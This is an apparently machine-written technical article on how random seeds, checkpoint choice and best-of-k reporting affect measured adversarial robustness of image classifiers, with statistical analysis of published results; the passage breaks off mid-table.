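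Gowal and colleagues' second setting is the closest measured case for training with extra images. Its spread of 0.25 points suggests that extra data doesn't necessarily make results less stable, but the extra images were half a million real photographs and the network was not a transformer.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* describes a 2021 result by David Picard on ordinary ImageNet training. The clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.5 points. Robust accuracy on ImageNet probably varies more, if only because most evaluations use 5,000 images instead of 50,000.

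Starting from a trained network also means that the seed no longer sets most of the initial weights, which are the same in every run. This could reduce the spread between seeds, but it could also hide some of it, since a different starting network might give a different result. The CIFAR-10 figures are not enough to tell whether either happens.

### When some seeds collapse

In single-step adversarial training, runs that differ only in their seed sometimes fall into two groups, one robust and one with almost no robustness. A standard deviation describes such runs poorly because they don't cluster around a typical value.

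Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free* (2020). The network's robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%. Meanwhile, as *SORA* (2026) describes, its accuracy under the weaker single-step attack used in training rises quickly. Clean accuracy stays high, so monitoring it doesn't reveal the failure.

Wong and colleagues found that the attack's step size and starting point, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs all affect the risk of collapse. They recommended starting the attack from a random point inside the perturbation budget, and stopping training when PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images collapses. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that training still fails occasionally at the recommended settings, and compares a run that never collapsed with one that collapsed around epoch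 26.

Experiments with three seeds per setting show how this affects averages. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several low-compute methods and attacked them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. The values in the last column of the table below are calculated from the published mean and standard deviation, assuming that the two runs with similar outcomes had equal accuracy and that the standard deviation was computed with a divisor of three.

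| Training method and network | Budget | Mean and standard deviation | Three runs that would give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, WRN-28-10 | 6/255 | 38.69 ± 26.54% | Two near 57%, one near 1% |
| Free training, PreActResNet-18 | 12/255 | 22.99 ± 16.26% | Two near 34%, one at 0% |
| Two-step PGD, PreActResNet-18 | 14/255 | 22.89 ± 15.26% | Two near 34%, one near 1% |
| Two-step PGD, PreActResNet-18 | 16/255 | 9.60 ± 13.37% | One near 29%, two near 0% |

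No FGSM training run came close to the average of 38.69%. When some runs collapse, the useful figures are the number that collapsed and the mean and spread of the others.

The seed affects whether training collapses only in a narrow range of perturbation budgets. With FGSM training of a WRN-28-10, all three runs at 4/255 were robust (69.59 ± 0.25%), all three at 8/255 collapsed to 0%, and the outcome varied between runs only at 6/255. A spread of 0.00 points can therefore mean that every run failed. The budget at which training collapses also depends on the network. At 8/255, the random-start recipe gave 46.08 ± 0.18% on the smaller PreActResNet-18, but all three runs collapsed on the WRN-28-10.

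Three successful runs are weak evidence that a method reliably avoids collapse. If 30% of seeds led to collapse, three runs would still all succeed about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The chi-square intervals do not account for this risk, because they assume normally distributed results with no separate group of failures.

Researchers have since proposed many remedies. *SORA* lists stronger random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from earlier perturbations. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* instead trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network lost and regained its robustness several times but ended up robust, which the paper takes as evidence that recovering from collapse matters more than the random start.

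Ten-step PGD training did not collapse in the same three-seed experiments, even at 16/255. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 51.33 ± 0.31% on PreActResNet-18 and 52.58 ± 0.20% on WRN-28-10, consistent with Gowal and colleagues' ten runs. Gowal and colleagues warn that using fewer than seven steps often leads to misleading gradients without special care.

### Certified robustness of ordinarily trained networks

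Changing the seed can also make a very large difference without any run collapsing. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, by Minh Le and Phuong Cao, reports such differences in certified robustness, which is measured with proofs instead of attacks.

Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on images of the surface of Mars, where the task is to detect frost. They used ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars frost. For each network, they then gave α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, up to five minutes to find a proof for each of the first 100 test images.

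They also split the 100 images into two halves, counted each network's proofs in each half, and calculated the correlation between the two counts across the ten networks. A correlation near 1 means that networks with more proofs in one half also tend to have more in the other.

| Data | Budget ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation, points | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
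| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

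The MNIST networks really do differ in robust accuracy. With correlations of at least 0.966, the choice of images explains very little of the differences, so testing on more images would not remove them. The Mars frost results are less clear. Most of the spreads are about 6 points, and with only 100 images, chance differences on single images could produce a spread of up to 5 points. The correlation of 0.311 is also imprecise because it comes from only ten networks, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79.

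Le and Cao stress that clean accuracy on MNIST varied by only 0.057 points, hundreds of times less than certified robustness did. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because they stopped every run at the same test accuracy, which forced the clean accuracies to be nearly equal. With this stopping rule, the runs may also have trained for different lengths of time, which could affect robustness.

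They then surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026 and noted the largest improvement in each. These ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. A chi-square test showed that the MNIST spread of 28.9 points was significantly larger than the largest of these improvements. The Mars frost spread of 11.8 points was significantly larger than the second-largest improvement, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not significantly larger than the largest (p = 0.17).

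The lack of error bars is a fair criticism of those papers, but the size comparison is weaker because Le and Cao used the largest of six Mars frost spreads. Five of the 11 improvements exceed the more typical spread of 6 points. Many of the surveyed papers also train networks specifically to make proofs succeed, and the seed spread of those networks may be quite different.

The result is even weaker evidence about PGD adversarial training. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on unaltered images but doesn't directly train the network to keep its answer when the image changes, so how large a change it tolerates depends partly on the seed. PGD adversarial training directly trains this tolerance, at the same budget that the evaluation later uses.

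The standard deviation also depends on the choice of budget, and Le and Cao picked a range over which certification goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.006 to 0.008 lowers the average certified share by 59 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. So if one network tolerates perturbations 0.001 larger than another, a difference of about 14% at ε = 0.007, their certified shares will differ by about 30 points. Modest differences in tolerance are enough to explain a standard deviation of 28.9.

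The verifier may add to the spread, because an image counts as a failure if verification doesn't finish within five minutes, even if no adversarial example exists. Two equally robust networks could therefore get different scores because one is easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues' ten networks, trained with PGD adversarial training and evaluated with strong attacks, had a spread less than a hundredth as large.

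## Why do runs differ, and is a lucky run a better model?

An ordinary image classifier that beats other runs of the same recipe on the test set is usually no better than they are on new images. Training is so sensitive that any tiny change leads to a different network, and each network correctly classifies a different mix of the borderline images. Robust accuracy may behave the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this directly.

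### Tiny changes lead to different networks

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of randomness makes runs differ. For each source, they did 100 training runs of a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, varying that source and holding the others fixed. They trained without adversarial examples, and clean accuracy was about 90%.

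| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of clean accuracy, points | Images that two runs label differently |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics processor's software | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Any one of the four sources produced nearly the full spread on its own. If each had added its own share of variance, all four together would have given a standard deviation of 0.47 points.

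For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first epoch and by 10.42 points after the third. By the end of training the two networks had similar accuracy, 90.0% and 90.12%, but two such networks generally disagree on about a tenth of the images. A one-bit change altered none of a linear model's predictions, but a network with a single hidden layer was already sensitive to it.

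In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) replicated the result by multiplying one weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. In short training runs, the small change caused less disagreement than a new seed because the difference had less time to grow.

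A seed therefore does not have a consistent effect the way a learning rate does. Any change to the recipe produces a new random outcome even if the seed stays the same, so training two methods with the same seed does not remove the randomness from their comparison. PGD adversarial training also randomizes the attack's starting points, but this need not widen the spread between runs if any single source of randomness is already enough to produce all of it.

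### Nearly independent errors

Jordan also studied whether runs that score higher produce better models. He trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, again without adversarial examples, 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. At the longest length, 64 epochs, clean accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

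Let ε be the share of runs that misclassify a given image. Over repeated runs, that image's result has a variance of ε(1−ε), which is zero if every run agrees and largest, at 0.25, if half the runs get it right. If an error on one image makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, the variances add up, and the variance of the test accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

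Jordan calls this the hypothesis of independent errors. For the 64-epoch runs, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The binomial formula gives 0.23. This is too high because the formula assumes that every image is equally likely to be misclassified, whereas most images get the same result in nearly every run.

Pairs of images also fit the hypothesis. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these results were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 22.0% of runs, and the observed figure was 21.8%. Of the nearly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

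### How much of the spread is real

Suppose some runs really were better than others. They would do slightly better on many images at once, so errors would be positively correlated and the observed variance would exceed the independent-errors prediction. Jordan proved that this excess, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in accuracy on the whole population of images:

$$\hat\sigma_D^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(s^2-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

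Here s is the standard deviation of the runs' accuracy on the test set, and σ_D is the distribution-wise spread, which measures real differences in quality between runs. For the 64-epoch runs, σ_D was 0.033 points, so real differences in quality made up about 5% of the variance on the test set. A run that scores 0.3 points above average on the test set should therefore score about 0.015 points above average on new images.

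A more direct check is to split the test set in half and see whether runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. Jordan did this with the odd-numbered and even-numbered images, 5,000 each. The best quarter of runs on the first half were about 0.26 points better than average on that half, assuming scores are normally distributed, but only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

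Choosing the best of many seeds would therefore have produced a higher test score but almost no improvement in the network.

### When a lucky run is better

The result depends on how the networks were trained and what images they are tested on. Jordan's estimates of the distribution-wise spread vary widely:

| Training and test data | Runs | Distribution-wise spread, points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.033 |
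| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, validation set | 1,000 | 0.034 |
| The same networks on ImageNet-V2, a replacement test set | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| The same networks on ObjectNet | 1,000 | 0.179 |
| The same networks on ImageNet-R | 1,000 | 0.181 |
| The same networks on ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 0.257 |
| Fine-tuning the language model BERT-base | 1,000 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning the larger BERT-large | 1,000 | 2.08 |

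After four epochs, the observed spread was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected from independent errors. Some networks had learned more than others, and their lead carried over to new images. A high learning rate can have a similar effect even in full-length training. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the observed spread only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance grew fivefold.

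Unstable fine-tuning is another exception. BERT-large had a test-set spread of 2.24 points, nearly all of it from real differences between the networks, so rerunning the fine-tuning and keeping the best network would help. For BERT-base the spread was 0.80 points, mostly noise from a test set of 1,725 examples.

Runs that are equally good on the original distribution can also differ on shifted test data. ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch all differ markedly from the ImageNet training images, and the distribution-wise spread on each was at least five times that on the validation set. Jordan doesn't know why the spread is larger. A run that does well on one shifted set is usually no better on the others, though accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketches, were modestly correlated.

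Single-step adversarial training is an exception when some seeds collapse to zero robustness, because the runs that don't collapse really are better networks.

### The same calculation for robust accuracy

Gowal and colleagues' ten PGD-trained networks had a spread of 0.23 points across seeds on 10,000 images. If errors under attack are also independent, putting that value into Jordan's formula gives the following estimates, which neither paper reports.

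The variance between runs is 0.0023², or 0.00000529. Multiplying by the 10,000 test images gives an average ε(1−ε) of 0.053. A fair coin flip has a variance of 0.25, so the spread is what one would see if 21% of the images were coin flips (0.053/0.25) and the other 79% had the same result in every run. Real images will have success rates anywhere between 0% and 100%, but the total variance is the same. Retraining produces as much variance as about 2,100 coin-flip images, while rerunning AutoAttack on one network produces as much as about ten.

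The probability that one run gets an image right and the other gets it wrong is 2ε(1−ε), which averages 10.6%. Two networks from the same recipe would then differ in this way on about 1,060 images. Their robust accuracies typically differ by only a few tenths of a point because these differences mostly cancel out, with roughly 530 in favour of each network.

The 10.6% is a rough estimate because ten runs don't determine the spread precisely. Combining Gowal and colleagues' two settings gives a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.36 points for the spread, which corresponds to between 6% and 26% discordant images. If runs also differ in real quality, the share of discordant images is lower, because those differences account for part of the spread.

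We can check the arithmetic against Summers and Dinneen's results for ordinary networks. Two runs gave different labels to 10.7% of images, so one was right and the other wrong on at most that share. If errors were independent, the spread in accuracy would be at most 0.23 points. The observed spreads were 0.21 to 0.26 points.

### Why the two errors should not be added

If errors are independent, adding seed spread to sampling error as if the two were separate counts the seed spread twice. For example, one network with a robust accuracy of 50.8% on 10,000 images has a sampling error of 0.50 points, and adding a seed spread of 0.23 points gives √(0.50² + 0.23²) = 0.55 points.

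To see why, draw one image and one run at random. The network is right with probability p, so the result has a variance of p(1−p). The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The first part is how much the result varies between runs on the same image. The second is how much the difficulty of the images varies. With the values above, 0.250 = 0.053 + 0.197. Dividing by 10,000 images and expressing each part as a standard deviation in points gives

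$$0.50^2\approx 0.23^2+0.44^2$$

The binomial standard error of 0.50 points therefore already includes the seed spread. The remaining 0.44 points come from which images happen to be in the test set, and would be there even if every run gave identical results.

If runs really differ in quality, so that their accuracy on the whole test distribution has standard deviation σ_D, the variance over new runs and new test sets is almost exactly p(1−p)/n + σ_D². If σ_D were as small as in Jordan's 64-epoch runs, the standard error would still round to 0.50 points. It would reach 0.55 points only if the whole seed spread of 0.23 points came from real differences.

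More seeds do little, then, for the precision of a single method's absolute robust accuracy. Averaging m runs on the same test set divides the run-to-run part by m but leaves the 0.44 points untouched:

| Runs averaged | Standard error, points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.44 |

Ten times the computation narrows the 95% interval only from ±0.98 to ±0.88 points. More test images would narrow it much further. If σ_D is only a few hundredths of a point, one network tested on enough images would also give its method's average almost exactly. But comparing two methods on the same images cancels much of the 0.44-point test-set sampling error.

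### Does independence hold under attack?

Jordan's variance decomposition applies to any kind of error, including errors under attack. But whether the distribution-wise spread is small depends on how networks behave, so it has to be measured.

The best theoretical reason to expect a similar result is a property called class-wise calibration, which *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) introduced. Suppose that 30% of runs label each of a group of images "cat". Runs are calibrated in this sense if 30% of those images really are cats, and likewise for every class and percentage. Jordan proved that for k classes, calibration implies a test-set variance of at least

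$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{n\,k}$$

For a robust error rate of 49.2% on 10,000 images in ten classes, the corresponding standard deviation is 0.22 points, close to the observed 0.23.

The match is probably a coincidence. For Jordan's ordinary networks the same bound gives 0.075 points, only half the observed spread, and there is no obvious reason why it should be so much tighter under attack. Calibration also implies that two runs give different labels as often as one run is wrong, which here means on 49.2% of attacked images. By the coin-flip calculation, 10.6% of images are discordant and both runs are wrong on 43.9%. To reach 49.2%, the two runs would have to choose different wrong labels on 88% of the images that both get wrong. Choosing at random among the nine wrong labels would give 89%. An attack tends to push an image towards a similar class, such as from cat to dog, so two runs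 probably agree on the wrong label much more often than that. (If the true spread were 0.36 points, the required share would be 64%, which is less extreme but still high.)

There are other reasons to doubt calibration under attack. The attack uses the true label to choose its perturbation, so the network's prediction depends on the label in a way it doesn't for ordinary images. Calibration is also known to weaken on hard data. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) tested 25 ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 networks and found that calibration got worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse again on the shifted images of CINIC-10. In the original calibration paper, networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images had an error rate of 68%, but two runs that differed only in initial weights or data order disagreed on just 59% of test images,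 because they shared many mistakes.

Errors could still be independent, since independence doesn't require calibration. But attacks might act like a distribution shift, which would make real differences between runs larger. This seems most likely for networks that never saw attacked images in training. Le and Cao's MNIST networks were of this kind, and their results on the two halves of the test images were strongly correlated. Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's result carries over to certified robustness at all. PGD adversarial training is a milder case because the network trains on attacked images, although AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used in training. Many researchers also stop adversarial training early to get the most robust checkpoint, whereas Jordan found independence only in networks trained to convergence.

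The available evidence on adversarially trained networks is indirect:

- Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained WRN-28-10 networks on different halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and attacked them with 20-step PGD. They split the average squared error into a part common to all networks and a part that varied between them, and the varying part was relatively small. This fits the coin-flip estimate, in which most images have nearly the same result in every run. However, their networks differed in training data as well as seed, and the split doesn't show whether errors on different images are correlated.
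- In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), the size of the perturbation needed to fool MNIST networks varied less across five training seeds than across images. Vulnerability is thus partly a property of the image, which again suggests that only borderline images change between runs.
- Patil and colleagues' SNAP networks had about the larger spread that independent errors would produce on only 1,000 images. A purely real difference in quality would not grow when the test set shrinks. But the methods differ and there were only four runs of each, so this is a weak hint.
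- Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that robust networks agreed less with each other as their training budget increased. They compared networks of different architectures on unattacked images, so the result says little about seeds.

The distribution-wise spread of PGD-trained networks is probably well below 0.23 points, but it could easily be several times the 0.033 points for ordinary training.

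### The missing experiment

No published study appears to record which images each of many PGD-trained runs gets right under attack, or to compare their scores on two halves of a test set. An experiment could fill this gap by training many networks with the same recipe and different seeds, running AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images for each network, and saving a 1 or 0 for every image instead of only the total. The share of zeros for each image estimates ε, and Jordan's estimator then gives the distribution-wise spread.

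With m runs, the average of ε(1−ε) is too low by a factor of (m−1)/m, and multiplying it by m/(m−1) corrects this. Without the correction, ten runs with independent errors would seem to truly differ in quality by about 0.07 points.

Part of the answer takes little computation, because two networks are enough to estimate the share of discordant images to within about half a percentage point. If that share were 6% instead of 10.6%, independent errors would account for only 0.17 of the 0.23 points, and the distribution-wise spread would be about 0.15.

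Measuring the seed spread precisely enough is harder. With ten runs, the estimate is too noisy to detect even a distribution-wise spread of 0.2 points at two standard errors. A hundred runs would be enough to detect a spread of about 0.12 points. Detecting a spread of 0.033 points would take about 19,000 runs, which is impractical for most recipes. But a difference in quality that small would hardly matter when judging a one-point gain.

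## How does reporting the best run or checkpoint distort a result?

Training a network several times and reporting only the best run overstates the method's robust accuracy. For PGD adversarial training, the overstatement averages 0.14 points with two runs and 0.38 points with ten. This is small compared with a one-point gain, but unlike sampling error, it always inflates the result.

### The best of k runs

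Suppose an author trains k networks with the same recipe, tests them all on the same images and reports the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest exceeds the mean on average by c_k σ, where

$$c_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(x) is the standard normal density, which gives the chance that one run lands near x, and Φ(x)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k−1 runs all land below x. The factor k appears because any of the runs could be the highest. For two runs, the integral equals 1/√π, or about 0.56. Larger k needs numerical integration, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results.

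| Runs | Average excess of the best run, in standard deviations | In points, for a seed spread of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 |

Gowal and colleagues' twenty runs give a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.36 points for the seed spread, so the excess for the best of five runs lies between 0.21 and 0.42 points.

Each additional run raises the expected best score by less than the one before. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.25 points, an author would need more than 10,000 runs to gain a full point on average by picking the best seed.

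Reporting the mean of all runs removes the upward bias that comes from reporting only the best one. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends another remedy, which is to plot the expected best validation score after 1, 2, 3 and more attempts, because which model scores highest can depend on how many attempts each one gets.

### Why more seeds give more extreme results

Picard (2021) ran the largest search over seeds in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measuring clean accuracy after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Picard trained a nine-layer residual network with 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each, and with 500 seeds for a minute each. On ImageNet, Picard used 50 seeds for each of three networks.

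| Data and network | Seeds | Mean ± standard deviation | Lowest and highest | Gap in standard deviations | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23% | 89.01%, 90.83% | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20% | 90.14%, 91.41% | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10% | 75.25%, 75.69% | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, first trained without labels | 50 | 75.15 ± 0.08% | 74.98%, 75.35% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
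| ImageNet, vision transformer, first trained without labels | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11% | 76.63%, 77.09% | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The last column uses the formula from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) for the average gap between the highest and lowest of n normal draws. This gap is twice the amount by which the highest draw exceeds the mean on average.

The gap between the best and worst runs tends to grow with the number of runs, so it means little unless the author also reports that number. Picard concludes that "black swan" seeds exist because the best and worst of 10,000 seeds differ by 1.82 points. But 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would produce a gap of about 1.77 points, so these seeds look extraordinary only because Picard tried so many.

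Picard argues that the ImageNet runs understate the variation, because all 50 runs of each network started from the same pretrained weights.

Few researchers deliberately try thousands of seeds, but Picard argues that they search over seeds unintentionally, because each trial-and-error adjustment to a method is in effect a new seed. Peer review then favours the highest scores among the more than 10,000 papers submitted each year to the major computer vision conferences. Picard thinks that the published methods generally work but that many of the reported gains are too large.

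### Choosing a checkpoint

A single run also produces many results to choose from, one for each saved checkpoint. The choice matters in adversarial training because robust accuracy usually peaks partway through and then falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and ended at 48.6%.

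Accuracy on attacked training images kept rising during the decline. The smaller updates let the network fit those images more closely, in ways that didn't carry over to new ones. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and neither regularization nor image augmentation worked better than stopping training early.

Most of the 8.2-point fall is a real loss of robustness, so keeping an earlier checkpoint gives a better network. Chance affects which checkpoint near the peak scores highest, because scores there fluctuate from one epoch to the next.

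Rice and colleagues report a final robust error of 51.4 ± 0.41%. According to their appendix, the ± is the standard deviation over the last five epochs of the run, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed.

Part of the 0.41-point variation is probably a real change in robustness rather than chance. If all of it came from independent errors on single images, Jordan's formula implies that one epoch's network would be right and another's wrong on about a third of the test images. That seems far too many for neighbouring epochs at a low learning rate, even though five epochs give only a rough estimate.

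Picking the best epoch by its test score adds the same kind of bias as picking the best run. Suppose ten checkpoints near the peak were equally robust and their test scores varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest score would then overstate their robust accuracy by 0.31 points on average.

An author can remove this bias with a validation set, which is a set of images used for neither training nor the final test. The author picks the checkpoint that does best on these images and then measures its robust accuracy on the test set. Because the test images did not affect the choice, that score is as likely to be too low as too high.

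Rice and colleagues tried this with a smaller network, setting aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. On the test set, the checkpoint they chose using those images had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, and the best checkpoint had 53.3%. The 0.2-point difference suggests that the bias was small. Part of the difference may reflect a checkpoint that really was slightly worse, which can easily happen when choosing with only 1,000 images.

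### Gowal and colleagues' best of two

Gowal and colleagues used validation images to choose both the checkpoint and the run. They considered adversarial training noisier than ordinary training, so they trained two networks for each setting. Throughout training, they attacked 1,024 validation images with 40-step PGD and kept each run's best checkpoint. They then tested the run with the higher validation score on the full test set with stronger attacks.

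The choice between the two runs is very noisy. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the sampling error on 1,024 images is about 1.6 points. Some of that error cancels when comparing the runs because both are scored on the same images. If the runs are equally good but differ on 10.6% of images, as the coin-flip estimate suggests, the difference between their validation scores has a standard deviation of √(0.106/1024), or 1.0 points.

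Real differences between runs are probably much smaller than that. Suppose true robust accuracy has a spread of 0.15 points across runs and two runs differ on 6% of images, which also fits the measured seed spread. Choosing the run that scores higher on the validation images would then pick the better one only 59% of the time and raise true robust accuracy by about 0.02 points on average.

But a noisy choice of run, based on validation images, does not bias the test score. If two runs are equally good, only the winner's validation score is inflated, by about 0.4 points on average. The reported test score could exceed the method's average by at most 0.13 points (0.56 × 0.23), and only if the whole seed spread were real and the validation images always identified the better run. Choosing between the runs on the test set would add 0.13 points even if neither run was really better.

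Averaging a network's weights during training can also make the choice of epoch matter less. Gowal and colleagues kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network stayed near its peak robust accuracy for about 25 epochs. When accuracy is stable for that long, a noisy validation score is less likely to lead to a poor checkpoint.

### A best run against a copied baseline

Selection bias distorts a comparison most when it affects only one method. Suppose an author trains a new method five times, reports the best run, and copies the baseline's result from an earlier paper that trained it once. If the two methods are equally good and both have a seed spread of 0.25 points, the new method will lead by 0.29 points on average. It will score higher five times in six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best.

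| Lead that arises by chance | One run against one run | Best of five against one run |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 50% | 83% |
| At least 0.5 points | 8% | 24% |
| At least 1 point | 0.2% | 1% |

Picking the best of five runs makes a false half-point gain three times as likely, but it rarely produces a false gain of a full point.

If the earlier paper also reported its best run, the two biases partly cancel. The best of ten runs has an average advantage of 0.17 points over the best of three. Readers can seldom calculate this advantage because papers rarely report the number of runs. The true number also includes runs abandoned during tuning, and a copied baseline gets none of these extra attempts.

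Copying published results can also lead to comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last. Rice and colleagues found that the published 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES depended on choosing the checkpoint that did best on the test set. When they trained TRADES themselves, it reached 55.9% at its best checkpoint but only 49.4% at the end. Ordinary PGD training with the same architecture, attack and choice of checkpoint reached 57.7%. Most of the difference between a best and a last checkpoint comes from robust overfitting, not luck, but it likewise favors the method reported at its best checkpoint. When Gowal and colleagues used validation images to choose checkpoints for both methods, TRADES was 1.1 points ahead of PGD training.

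Running the baseline again avoids both problems, and the result can differ noticeably from the published one. Gowal and colleagues repeated Rice and colleagues' PGD training on a larger network and got 52.91%, while the original network scored 53.38%. Seed variation or small software differences could explain the 0.47-point gap.

### One test set for a whole field

Even if every author used a validation set, the field would still be selecting on the test set, because researchers build on the methods that scored well on it. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains that, in principle, someone who adapts to earlier scores can overfit a test set substantially with relatively few evaluations.

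Recht and colleagues looked for this effect with their new CIFAR-10 images, and extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They call the part of a test score that comes from adapting to the test images the adaptivity gap. Clean accuracy fell on the new images, but those images could simply have been harder, so Recht and colleagues compared older and newer networks. If the newer networks' scores came from years of tuning on the same test set, their lead over the older ones should shrink on new images.

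Instead, the lead grew, with each point of difference on the original CIFAR-10 test set corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet to about 1.1. The rankings also stayed nearly the same. In the first study, none of the 30 CIFAR-10 networks moved more than four places. The biggest moves were among networks within a point of each other, and chance alone would produce such swaps, given an interval of about ±1.2 points on the new images.

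As another check, Recht and colleagues retuned a network on the new images, where its accuracy had fallen by about eight points. The best of 175 combinations of three training settings recovered only 0.6 points. If the original settings had suited only the old test images, retuning should have recovered much more.

These results don't rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues note that adaptation could have inflated all the networks' scores by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings and gaps intact.

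The effect may be small partly because networks make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows, in theory and in experiments, that this similarity lets a test set be reused more before results overfit to it. Selecting the best network can overfit to the test set only through errors that differ between networks, and these account for the smaller part of the sampling error among PGD-trained runs of one recipe.

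There is less evidence for robust accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) confirms that scores on the original CIFAR-10 test set closely track those on two replacement sets, but only for clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues also found a correlation for robust accuracy, but Li and colleagues found that the gaps between networks shrank on shifted test sets. Overfitting to the original test set could explain the smaller gaps, but so could the corrupted images that made up most of the shifted sets.

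Chance can raise the top result in a field by only a limited amount. If a hundred equally good methods each had one run and a seed spread of 0.25 points, the top one would exceed the average by about 0.6 points. That is enough to reorder neighbours on a leaderboard, but it explains almost none of the 30-point gap between Madry and colleagues' network and the top RobustBench entry of April 2026.

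## How should two training methods be compared, and how many runs does it take?

A sound comparison tests both methods on the same images, trains each method more than once and calculates the error from per-image results. On CIFAR-10, two to four runs per method are probably enough to detect a one-point gain. A half-point gain may be undetectable even with unlimited runs, because the test set has only 10,000 images.

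### Two networks on the same images

Suppose a researcher attacks two trained networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Each image then falls into one of four groups. These counts are invented:

| | B right under attack | B wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
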